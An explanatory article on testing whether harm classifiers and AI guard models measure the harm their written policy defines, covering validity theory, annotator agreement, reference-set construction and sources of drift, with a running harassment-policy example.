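# Do harm classifiers measure the harm their policy defines? How to test construct validity and detect drift

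## What it means for a harm classifier to be valid

A harm classifier automatically labels or scores content for a harm named in a written policy, which sets out what content or conduct counts as a violation and which exceptions apply. Social media platforms run harm classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Harm classifiers include commercial moderation services, "guard models" (language models trained to judge whether a message is safe) and general-purpose language models prompted to make the same judgment.

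A harm classifier scores words or pixels, and its users treat the score as a measure of the harm that the policy defines. That harm is a construct, something a measure is meant to capture but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. Psychologists have argued about construct validity since the 1950s, mostly over tests of anxiety, intelligence and school achievement, and much of their work also applies to harm classifiers.

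A hypothetical platform's harassment policy forbids threatening or degrading an identifiable person. A polite message that reads "I know which bus your daughter takes, and I would hate for anything to happen to her" violates the policy. A message full of swearing that calls a blender a worthless piece of junk does not, because it doesn't target a person. A classifier could be right about nearly every message on the platform and still get both of these wrong.

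### How the classifiers work and where their verdicts go

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the older way of building a harm classifier. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under an existing policy and train a model to tell the two apart. The model is never given the policy text, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Many guard models are built the same way, starting from a language model. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for example, describes how Nvidia fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3, a small open model with four billion parameters, to apply a list it had adopted of thirteen core categories of unsafe content, plus finer ones such as malware and fraud.

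The Nvidia model also accepts a custom policy as an optional input, and some newer systems make that input central. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents another such model, motivates the design by pointing out that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health platform, yet most guard models give it the same label in both places. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content.

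Classifier verdicts serve several purposes. Some block content, as when OpenAI checks images and videos during generation and stops unsafe ones. Others send content on for further review. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall (they catch nearly all the relevant content but raise many false alarms) and passes what they flag to a slower model. On many platforms, a flag puts a post into a queue for human moderators. Researchers also use verdicts to measure how safe an AI model is, without affecting any users. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges as a source of reward in training, used a guard model called Qwen3Guard to score all 76,800 responses from each training run and find out how much harm the training judge had missed.

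The effect of a false alarm depends on how the classifier is used. A routing filter sends a harmless post for a second look, while a blocking filter stops it from being posted. In a safety evaluation, the false alarm becomes an error in a published finding.

### From harm to action

Somebody writes a policy about a harm, annotators label content according to the policy, a model trained on those labels produces a score, and an operator picks a threshold at which the platform takes a given action. Each step can lose information about the harm, and later steps rarely recover it.

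Validity can first be lost when the harm categories are written, before any model exists. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policy frameworks, and sorted them by whether they concern the AI's output, the user's intent or the user's own situation. Only 15 concerned the user's situation, and none of those covered ongoing harm that another person inflicts on the user. One child-safety framework has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition covers only what the model must not say. A classifier can apply such a category correctly without flagging a child's message that an adult at home hits her.

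Annotators then have to apply the policy, and policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Two of the researchers independently labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, on which 1 is perfect). Yet among posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled, the researchers judged about one in six to be safe. Some of that gap may come from errors by Bluesky and some from the unpublished rules that its human moderators follow, so two careful groups can use the same label definitions and still produce different labels.

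Training a model on the labels adds another gap between the policy and the classifier, and this one is harder to spot. The model learns whatever patterns distinguish the two sets of examples, whether or not they match the policy's definition of harm. If most of the harassing examples contain swearing, for instance, the model may learn to use swearing to predict the label.

Setting a threshold means deciding what counts as harm. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and *Jev-as-a-Reward* counted "controversial" as safe to restrict its measures to clear harm. This choice is defensible, and the paper discloses it. A lower threshold would have produced more measured harm from the same responses. The last step is acting on the verdict, and a delay there can make even a correct verdict useless. A flag on the note about the daughter's bus doesn't help her if it sits in a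 review queue for three days.

### What the theories of validity would demand

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to validate a test when no available outcome adequately defines the quality being measured. When a tester only wants to predict an observable outcome, validation is easy, because the tester can record the outcome and correlate it with the test scores. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation shows that X predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator therefore checks what else X correlates with. Correlations of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness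 support the anxiety interpretation, while negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against ambition.

For the harassment classifier, this means listing what else its scores might measure, such as rudeness or any mention of violence, and then finding messages that should score differently if it measures one of those instead of harassment. Even a large test set can't show whether the classifier measures harassment or rudeness if all the threats in it are rude.

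By the 1990s the usual doctrine split validity into three types, concerning a test's content, its relation to a criterion and its construct, and treated them as substitutes for one another. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that all three were evidence for a single judgement about what a score means and what it justifies doing. On his view, validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores also depend on who responds and in what setting. A claim that a classifier has been validated therefore has to specify whose messages it was validated on, in which languages and for what action. Since those things change, validation has to continue. Messick also counted the social consequences of using the scores as part of the evidence, which other theorists still dispute. The current professional standards for testing are close to his view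 on the main point. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes their definition, which ties validity to how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation for a given use.

Messick's framework requires so much that practitioners struggled to apply it. Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, offered a more workable procedure, in which evaluators state the intended interpretation and use of a score as a chain of claims, then test each one. For the harassment classifier, the statement might be "A score above 0.8 means that the message violates the harassment policy, and the platform may hide it without human review," which combines several claims.

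- Scoring: the number reflects the message and not some accident of formatting, and the same message gets about the same number twice.
- Generalisation: what holds for the messages in the test holds for other messages of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: what holds in the test holds for live traffic, including threats that the test's authors never thought of.
- Implication: hiding the message unseen is a reasonable response to such a score.

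*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, advises collecting evidence for the most questionable assumption first. For a harm classifier, that is probably extrapolation, so an auditor with only a week should test polite threats before re-measuring agreement on obvious insults. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) similarly compared exactly what a developer claims an AI system can do with what the developer tested. They concluded that a high score on a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice science questions mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions and largely fails to support a claim about general reasoning.

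*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough, because almost everything correlates a little with almost everything else. On a strict reading, validity is not a matter of degree, because the attribute either affects the scores or does not, and how precisely it does so is a separate question.

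Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist is hard to apply to a harm classifier, because people created the category "violates the harassment policy" by writing the policy. Still, whether a message threatens an identifiable person is a fact about the message and its setting, and that fact can cause a score to rise. It is less clear that "degrading" describes such a fact. If policy experts cannot agree, after discussion, which messages degrade someone, a follower of Borsboom could reasonably doubt that there is an attribute for the classifier to measure.

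The causal demand, however, is easier to meet for harm classifiers than in psychology. An auditor can remove the threat from a message, leave its tone and length nearly unchanged, and score it again within a second, whereas no experimenter can raise a patient's anxiety by a set amount while holding everything else about the patient constant. Kane's chain is the better plan for a whole audit because it takes into account how the score is used, but experiments that follow Borsboom's approach test most directly what the score responds to.

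### How the theory reached computer systems

Machine learning developed largely without these ideas. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) introduced them to the field, arguing that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, the observable stand-in a system uses for it. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants. It is meant to measure the risk of reoffending, but its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and misses undetected crimes. Another example is a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted future costs of care as a stand-in for future needs. Only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. Even perfect cost predictions would not have fixed this, because Black patients had incurred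 very different costs from white patients with comparable needs, due to differences in access to care.

Jacobs and Wallach turned the psychologists' theory into questions one can ask about any scoring system. The first is whether the system is reliable, meaning that it gives similar outputs for similar inputs at different times. They cite a New York teacher whom one system rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. For validity, they list seven aspects. The scores should look plausible, cover the whole construct, agree with other sound measures of it, avoid measuring different constructs, predict related facts from outside the system, and support sensible hypotheses about the construct. Someone should also examine the consequences of using the scores. Unlike Borsboom, they hold that validity is always a matter of degree.

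Harm classifiers fit this scheme well, and in one respect better than the systems it came from, because an auditor can compare the scores with a written harassment policy. Teacher effectiveness never had an official definition. People can still disagree about what the policy means, as the trouble with "degrading" shows, but having the text leaves much less to disagree about.

### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

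Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, which is how often it matches the labels on a held-out set of examples. When a harm is rare, accuracy is nearly useless by itself. Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7 percent of randomly sampled Bluesky posts were unsafe, so a classifier that flags nothing would be 97.3 percent accurate. On the same posts, Bluesky's deployed moderation system had a precision of 1.00 (every post it flagged was unsafe) and a recall of 0.12 (it caught about one unsafe post in eight). Gemini 3.5, a general-purpose model working from the full policy text, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, so it caught two thirds of the unsafe posts, but nearly half the posts it flagged were safe. Despite these differences, the figures imply an accuracy of about 97.6 percent for both systems.

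Precision and recall fix that fault, but all these figures compare the classifier with labels, which are themselves a measurement. Cronbach and Meehl made this point with psychiatrists' ratings of "compulsive rigidity". One psychiatrist had rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to trust such a rating over the test it was supposed to check. An instrument can also become better than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. So when the harassment classifier and an annotator disagree about a message, the annotator is not automatically right. They may also agree because they share a mistake. Annotators in a hurry may react to tone, and the classifier then learns tone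 from their labels and scores well on the held-out labels because the same annotators wrote them.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also found that high overall agreement between safety benchmarks can mask failures in single categories of harm. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins and Ekka (2026) looked for gaps that no list of test examples would reveal. They trained three toxicity classifiers that did well on the usual metrics, marked out box-shaped regions in the models' internal representations of harmful content, and used formal proofs to check whether the classifiers would label any point in those regions safe. Every configuration they tried had such points. These points may not correspond to any sentence a person could type, so the result does not measure how many harmful texts the classifiers miss, but it shows that high test metrics do not rule out such misses.

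### Messick's two threats

Messick named two ways a measure can fail its construct. In construct underrepresentation, the measure is too narrow and leaves out part of what it should cover. In construct-irrelevant variance, it is too broad, and its scores respond reliably to something unrelated to the construct. In his examples, a science test that demands advanced reading skills underestimates what poor readers know about science, and a familiar passage in a reading test raises the scores of pupils who already know it. He thought both threats were present in every assessment.

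The harassment classifier can have both problems for the same reason. Suppose it has learned to detect only rudeness, and policy experts have labelled 1,000 messages as follows.

| Kind of message | Number | Violates the policy | Rudeness detector flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude attack on a person | 90 | yes | yes |
| Polite threat to a person | 10 | yes | no |
| Rude complaint about a product | 30 | no | yes |
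| Civil and harmless | 870 | no | no |

The ten missed threats are cases of underrepresentation, and the thirty flagged complaints are cases of irrelevant variance. The detector still classifies 960 of the 1,000 messages correctly, with 75 percent precision and 90 percent recall. Many teams would be content to ship a detector with those figures, but this one does not measure harassment. Rudeness here is a proxy, an observable feature that often accompanies the harm and that the classifier responds to instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether real classifiers rely on tone in this way.

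Deciding what counts as irrelevant takes argument. Messick called the question "tricky and contentious", noting that communication skill is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of some broader mathematical competence. Similarly, rudeness is irrelevant to whether a message threatens someone but plausibly relevant to whether it degrades them, so an auditor who treats every response to tone as an error is misreading the policy.

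### Four sources of drift

Drift is a growing gap between what the classifier flags and what it should flag under the current policy. It has four sources, which require different fixes.

A policy can change while its classifier stays the same. If a platform adds a ban on posting someone's home address, the classifier will score messages containing home addresses as it did before, and those scores will now be wrong. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model that takes its rules as an input, lists this among the main failings of fixed taxonomies. OpenAI had a minor version of this problem when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a set of examples from 2022 and had to adapt one of its policies to account for changes since then. Jacobs and Wallach warn more generally that when repeated measurements disagree, the construct may have changed even though the instrument is working, as when an adult's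 measured height falls with age because the adult has become shorter.

Labelling practice can change even when the policy does not. For example, a new supervisor might tell annotators to count sarcasm as degrading, so that new labels begin to disagree with the classifier. Because the classifier is evaluated against these labels, the measured gap widens even if the classifier fits the policy as well as before. If the platform then retrains the classifier on the new labels, the measured gap closes, but both the labels and the classifier may have moved away from the policy text.

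A change in traffic can lower a classifier's precision. If the blender turns out to be faulty, rude complaints about products might rise from 30 to 240 in the next 1,000 messages, while civil messages fall to 660. The rudeness detector would then flag 330 messages, of which 90 are violations, so its precision would drop from 75 to 27 percent even though the policy, labels and model are unchanged.

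The classifier itself can also change. Its developers may retrain it, replace the underlying language model, reword the prompt or lower the threshold, say from 0.8 to 0.7. A platform that licenses its classifier from a vendor may not know about these changes.

Two other kinds of gap can look like drift. One is a proxy that the classifier learned in its original training. The detector relied on rudeness before the blender affair made that reliance more harmful, and testing it on a polite threat at launch would have revealed the problem. A gap can also exist when the classifier is given the policy text. *LPG* (2026), which presents another policy-reading guard model, reports that models left to reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on safety priors from their earlier training.

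A safety margin is benign or low-risk content that a developer knowingly blocks to miss less harm. OpenAI comes close to this when it launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are. Messick discussed a similar practice in testing, where institutions adjust scores to bring about a social result they want. He asked psychologists to keep such adjustments separate from the valid assessment of the construct, whatever their merits as policy. Developers should keep safety margins separate in the same way. If the harassment team decides to hide borderline messages during an election, it should record which messages, why and until when. Otherwise, a year later, the false alarms from the margin will look just like those from a classifier that has drifted.

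## Turning the policy into a definition and reference labels

The auditor first defines what the classifier should flag, in enough detail that careful readers would give the same message the same label. Experts then use this definition to label a reference set, a fixed collection of items that the auditor uses to check other labellers and the classifier. This stage produces what psychologists call content evidence, which is evidence about whether the definition and the test items cover the whole harm and nothing else.

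### Stating the intended use

A researcher who studies how people react to insults wants labellers to report their own reactions, while a platform wants them to apply its rule even if they disagree with it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for anyone designing a moderation system, so the harassment policy needs them.

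The statement of use should also specify what the labeller is judging and in what context. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked harmless replies unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Majumdar and colleagues had their labellers judge each Bluesky post without its thread, and acknowledge that rudeness in a reply may depend on the conversation. For the harassment classifier, the statement might be "Decide whether the platform may hide this message under the harassment policy, given the message and the one it answers."

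### Breaking the policy into conditions

Long policies pack several ideas into one sentence. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes prompts that tell a language model to extract the rules from a platform's policy, split any rule that contains more than one concern, and merge duplicates without dropping anything. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also records how the rules affect one another. It uses public policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Two experts split each policy statement into minimal rules and a third settled their disagreements, which produced 93 rules and 92 relations. One rule can override another, as an exception does, set a condition that must be met before the other applies, shift the other's threshold, or have no effect on it.

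The harassment policy is a single sentence, but applying it takes five judgments.

1. The message concerns a real person.
2. Its readers could tell who that person is.
3. It states or implies that someone will hurt that person.
4. It degrades that person, meaning that it presents them as worthless or less than human.
5. It repeats someone else's words in order to report them, condemn them or ask for help.

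A message violates the policy if it meets conditions 1 and 2, meets at least one of conditions 3 and 4, and does not meet condition 5. The platform's sentence contains no exception for reported abuse, so someone with authority over the policy has to approve condition 5. Condition 4 also needs a ruling, because "degrading" could cover anything from a slur to a bad performance review. The definition above excludes criticism of someone's work, but the experts may later find that this exclusion is too broad.

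Next, the auditor writes benign look-alikes, which are messages that resemble violations but fail one of the conditions. An auditor can do this systematically by writing messages that fail each condition in turn.

| Message | Identifiable person | Threat | Degrading | Reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know which bus your daughter takes, and I would hate for anything to happen to her" | yes | yes | no | no | violation |
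| "Somebody should break every landlord's legs" | no | yes | no | no | allowed |
| "Dana, this report is late and half the figures are wrong" | yes | no | no | no | allowed |
| "My ex wrote 'I'll be outside your flat tonight.' What should I do?" | yes | yes | no | yes | allowed |
| "See you at your place tonight" | yes | unclear | no | no | undecided |

The landlord message is ugly, and most people would want it removed, but this policy doesn't cover it. If the platform wants to remove it, the platform should change the policy or use a different one. If labellers quietly mark it as harassment, the label no longer matches the policy's definition.

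The last message might come from a friend or a stalker. Lu and colleagues call such cases underdetermined, and deliberately included 1,248 of them among the 2,166 image-and-text cases in their benchmark. A labeller who must choose between "violation" and "allowed" has to guess in these cases, and the finished data doesn't distinguish those guesses from labels the evidence supports.

Experts should record an answer for each condition as well as the verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can reconstruct it later. It also warns that when annotators report both a label and a guideline, they may pick the label first and then look for a guideline that fits. Asking about the conditions first and computing the verdict from the answers makes this harder, though a determined annotator can still choose answers that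 produce the verdict they want.

A verdict alone also makes it hard to see how a classifier went wrong. The message to Dana and the request for help are both allowed, but for unrelated reasons, and a classifier could get both right just because neither contains swearing. Lu and colleagues tested ten models on the separate steps, scoring most of them by F1, a combination of precision and recall that is high only when both are. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for safety work, had the highest F1 of the models scored on recognising prohibited content, at 83.7 out of 100, but it scored zero at recognising when one rule overrides another. Lu and colleagues also changed the stated audience or purpose while keeping the image and text fixed. The best model got every version of a case right 35.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.2 percent for human experts.

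### A constitution for each harm

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe how Cisco puts all of this into one long document per harm, called a constitution. Cisco had previously defined harassment in three places: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of rulings by human reviewers, and a prompt buried in code. These contradicted one another on, for example, whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team resolved each contradiction and merged the three sources into one document of more than 300 lines. Cisco generates its classification prompts, labelling guidelines, customer documentation and test suites from this document, and regenerates them when it changes.

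Each constitution has ten parts, including a definition, the required elements, boundaries with neighbouring harms, worked examples, and an instruction on how readily to flag when in doubt. Harassment has three required elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The message about the daughter's bus meets all three. A single degrading remark might not meet the third, even though the hypothetical platform's policy forbids it. Labels made under Cisco's constitution therefore could not serve as reference labels for that platform.

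Under the constitution, each conversation gets two labels, one for intent (someone is trying to cause or obtain harm) and one for content (harmful material appears in the conversation). If a user asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, there is intent without content. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread without knowing that people are using it to coordinate abuse against someone, there may be content without intent. The operator of a consumer chatbot may only need to block harmful content, while a company's security team may want to know about repeated attempts that failed. Neither could pick out those cases from a single combined label.

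To find gaps in a constitution, Berlin and Swanda have models from different vendors label the same conversations. An AI agent traces each disagreement to a section of the document and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. This made the labels far more consistent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 when they used the constitution.

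Berlin and Swanda also conclude that models apply such documents more consistently than people do. Their evidence is strong for non-violent crime. Three human annotators failed to agree unanimously on intent in 301 of every 1,000 test conversations, compared with 84 for three models. One reason is that most annotators did not flag requests to pirate films, although the constitution lists piracy. For harassment, the rates were 43.4 and 37.9 per 1,000, a difference of about two conversations in the 392-conversation test.

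Consistent labels can still be wrong. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and on the same test set it missed 65 percent of the harassment. Seventeen of the 26 misses were requests to fabricate defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After a series of narrow corrections drawn from other data, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.65, but the constitution still missed 48 percent. Models that agreed perfectly when applying the first version would have made the same mistakes, so human judgments were needed to expose them.

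### Testing the wording of a policy

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) found ambiguous wording by changing the words while keeping the same labeller, a method they call Binocular Labeling.

1. People draft a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labelling system built on GPT-4 labels the same content under each version.
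3. People read only the items whose two labels differ, decide which label is more faithful to the original policy, and revise the wording that caused the trouble.
4. They repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

Suppose the rewrite changes "degrading an identifiable person" to "humiliating a specific individual". A sarcastic review of a named chef's cooking might now count as a violation when it didn't before. The mismatch shows that "degrading" is unclear, and the team can add a sentence about criticism of someone's work.

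The team needed clear policies because they trained CoPE on data in which the same text violated one policy and complied with another. CoPE is a nine-billion-parameter model that predicts whether a text violates a given policy. For each harm, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones. For some harms they also made versions with small changes, such as removing one protected group from a hate speech policy. A model that had only learned what harassment usually looks like would fail on this data, because the right answer changes while the text stays the same. The training method works only if each policy determines the answer. If a policy is vague, the model can label texts by how offensive they generally seem instead of by the policy.

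CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 on the team's hate speech test, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o. Its lowest score for any harm was 0.73, on harassment, though GPT-4o did much worse and detected only 17 percent of violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether harassment is inherently harder to classify or their harassment data was inconsistent.

The paper defines a clear policy as one on which human readers agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, but its procedure uses a weaker test and stops when one automated labeller agrees with itself across two wordings of the policy. If that labeller reads "threat" as "angry mention of violence" in both versions, the labels match and nobody reviews them. The team also avoided rules that require inferring an author's intentions or knowing anything beyond the text. This makes agreement easier to reach, but the message about the bus is a threat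 only because readers infer what its author means. A harassment policy written under those constraints could pass the agreement test by leaving out polite threats.

### Instructions or examples

Labellers can also learn a policy from past decisions instead of written rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches using ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 labelled Bluesky posts. To test written rules, they gave models Bluesky's label definitions, then also the reasons behind its rules, then detailed rules about what falls under each label. To test past decisions, they gave models ten moderation decisions per label, along with ten safe posts.

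Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25 percent on randomly sampled posts. The best results from instructions and from examples were nearly identical, with F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.59 respectively for Gemini 3.5. But using examples made the open model Gemma 4 about six and a half times slower and made labelling the benchmark with GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much. Typical cases of each violation worked best as examples. Choosing the past cases most similar to the post under review led models to flag too many posts, especially as rude.

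Instructions are a better basis for a reference set than past moderation decisions, partly because they cost less. An auditor can also read a rule and dispute it, while past decisions include mistakes. Of the posts that Bluesky moderated, the researchers judged only 83.7 percent to be unsafe. The instructions in this comparison had a weakness too, because Bluesky's rules for human moderators are unpublished and the researchers had to assemble the details from a vendor's documentation and a transparency report.

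### Building the reference set and checking its coverage

Sampling live traffic at random is a poor way to fill a reference set. On Bluesky, where 2.7 percent of posts were unsafe, 1,000 random posts would include only about 27 unsafe ones to cover every kind of harm. Searching for posts similar to known violations finds many more. Among posts that closely resembled moderated ones but had escaped moderation, 34.6 percent were unsafe.

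*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set labeled and adjudicated by specialists trained in the policy. Pinterest accepts that the set is small and expensive in order to get trustworthy labels and a wide range of content. To measure that range, the team sorts images into 256 clusters by what they show and calculates the share of clusters with at least one item in the set. A second measure compares how often each cluster occurs in the set and on the platform, from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. Pinterest doesn't aim for 0 because it deliberately includes extra rare and difficult cases. A model estimates which new items least resemble those already in the set, and the specialists label these new items first.

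These clusters group messages by subject, which isn't enough for harassment. The message about the bus might fall in a cluster of ordinary messages about the school run, and that cluster would count as covered whether or not it contained a threat. The harassment team should therefore also count its items by condition, to make sure it has polite threats, rude threats, polite and rude degradation, and look-alikes that fail each condition. It also needs enough of each, because small samples give imprecise estimates of recall. If a classifier catches 8 of 10 polite threats, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 49 to 94 percent. If it catches 40 of 50, the interval narrows to about 67 to 89 percent.

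A set built this way no longer resembles live traffic, so its raw error rates don't reflect those in production. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 suspected violations and 1,000 probable non-violations for each harm, then weighted the results by how common the harm was in production (0.88 percent of conversations for harassment).

Two experts should label each item independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Language models can save the experts some time. Lu and colleagues had two models label every case twice and sent experts any case in which the labels differed. They also had experts audit 300 of the unanimous cases, because models can make the same mistake. They discarded cases that remained ambiguous after expert review, which made the benchmark cleaner but also easier than live traffic. An auditor would do better to keep such cases and mark them as disputed.

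### Agreement and correctness

To calculate Cohen's kappa, let p_o be the share of items on which two labellers agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The 1,000 messages used earlier to illustrate the rudeness detector consist of 90 rude attacks, 10 polite threats, 30 rude complaints and 870 civil messages. An expert applying the policy would flag the 100 attacks and threats, while a hurried annotator who flags everything rude would flag 120 messages. They would agree on the 90 rude attacks and the 870 civil messages, so p_o is 0.96. By chance they would both flag 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 of the messages and both pass 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so p_e is 0.804. Kappa is therefore 0.156 / 0.196, or about 0.80, even though the annotator missed every polite threat.

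Kappa also depends on the mix of items. The two labellers of ModerationBench disagreed on 314 of the 4,000 posts, so they agreed on 92 percent. About 30 percent of the posts ended up labelled unsafe. If each labeller flagged posts at that rate, chance agreement would be 58 percent and kappa 0.81, in line with the 0.813 that Majumdar and colleagues report. The same calculation gives a kappa of only about 0.41 for the 1,000 random posts, which had 31 disagreements, and about 0.40 for the posts that Bluesky had moderated. These are estimates, because the paper doesn't give each labeller's own flag rate. The pooled figure is much higher because it combines mostly unsafe posts with mostly safe ones, including 1,000 from verified organisations on which the labellers never disagreed. Most of the disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, the labels closest to harassment, so 0.813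 probably overstates how well people agree about harassment on live traffic.

Tian and colleagues measure reliability separately from correctness. Reliability is how well labellers agree with one another, which they measure with kappa, and correctness is how well the labels match the expert reference set. Low reliability suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. If reliability is high but correctness is low, the labellers are all making the same mistake, probably because they share a misunderstanding of the policy. The remedy is to retrain everyone on that part of the policy.

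Two annotators who both label by tone would have a kappa of 1. On the 1,000 messages above, 96 percent of their labels would also be correct, so the shared misreading would be hard to detect. On a reference set with 50 messages of each of the four kinds, only 50 percent would be correct. The diagnosis therefore works only if the reference set contains enough of the cases that people are likely to misread.

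Majority voting removes labellers' individual slips, but it doesn't correct a misreading they share. At Pinterest, taking the majority vote of three non-experts instead of one person's label improved accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. If all three judge by tone, though, the majority label will reflect tone too. Experts can also share a misreading, and there is no reference set to check their labels against. The best available protection is to have the people who wrote the policy check a sample of the experts' labels. The experts also need to relabel the set whenever the policy changes.

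### Labellers with broader and narrower concepts of harm

Some disagreement comes from stable differences between people. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, built a questionnaire to measure how broadly a person applies concepts of harm. It presents 40 short scenarios, ten each for bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder, and asks how strongly the respondent agrees that each is an example of the concept. Higher scores mean the person applies the concepts more broadly.

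Across samples of 350, 301 and 339 people, respondents who applied one concept broadly tended to apply the others broadly, and scores for the four concepts had correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. Respondents with broader concepts tended to be more politically liberal and, in the one sample where McGrath and Haslam measured it, to hold a morality centred on preventing harm. Women scored somewhat higher than men (4.22 against 4.04 on a six-point scale in the second sample). Age made no significant difference in that sample, which was made up of American online workers. These relationships were modest, and in the third sample, of Australian students, all the predictors together explained only 12 percent of the variation.

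*Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts* uses a related set of scales to separate two kinds of breadth, which were only moderately correlated. Horizontal breadth means applying a concept to new kinds of case, and vertical breadth means applying it to milder ones. A harassment labeller with horizontal breadth might flag the landlord message, because threats against groups feel similar to harassment. A labeller with vertical breadth might flag the message to Dana.

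Neither set of studies tested content labellers, so nobody should use the scale to reject applicants for labelling jobs. Auditors can, however, use it to test whether labellers follow the policy. If the labellers with the broadest concepts still flag the most messages after training, they are applying their own concept instead of the policy's. Selecting a demographically balanced team would not solve this. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found individual rating habits and moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories. Labellers may also react to a writer's dialect, which is a separate problem from the breadth of their concepts.

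### One label or several

The case for settling on one label is strongest when a platform must either hide a message or leave it up. Users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms* adds that prescriptive guidelines put the chosen standard in writing, where people can criticise it. It treats disagreement as a problem to fix, because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

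The opposing view is that some disagreement is information about the harm itself. *PluriHarms* (2026) warns that averaging it away could build a narrow set of values into AI systems. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple model of each demographic group's labelling rules to the chatbot ratings. For most groups, they found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Majority voting would remove those judgments from the data. However, *PluriHarms* and similar work mostly concern what AI systems should treat as harmful in general, not whether a message breaks a particular platform's rule.

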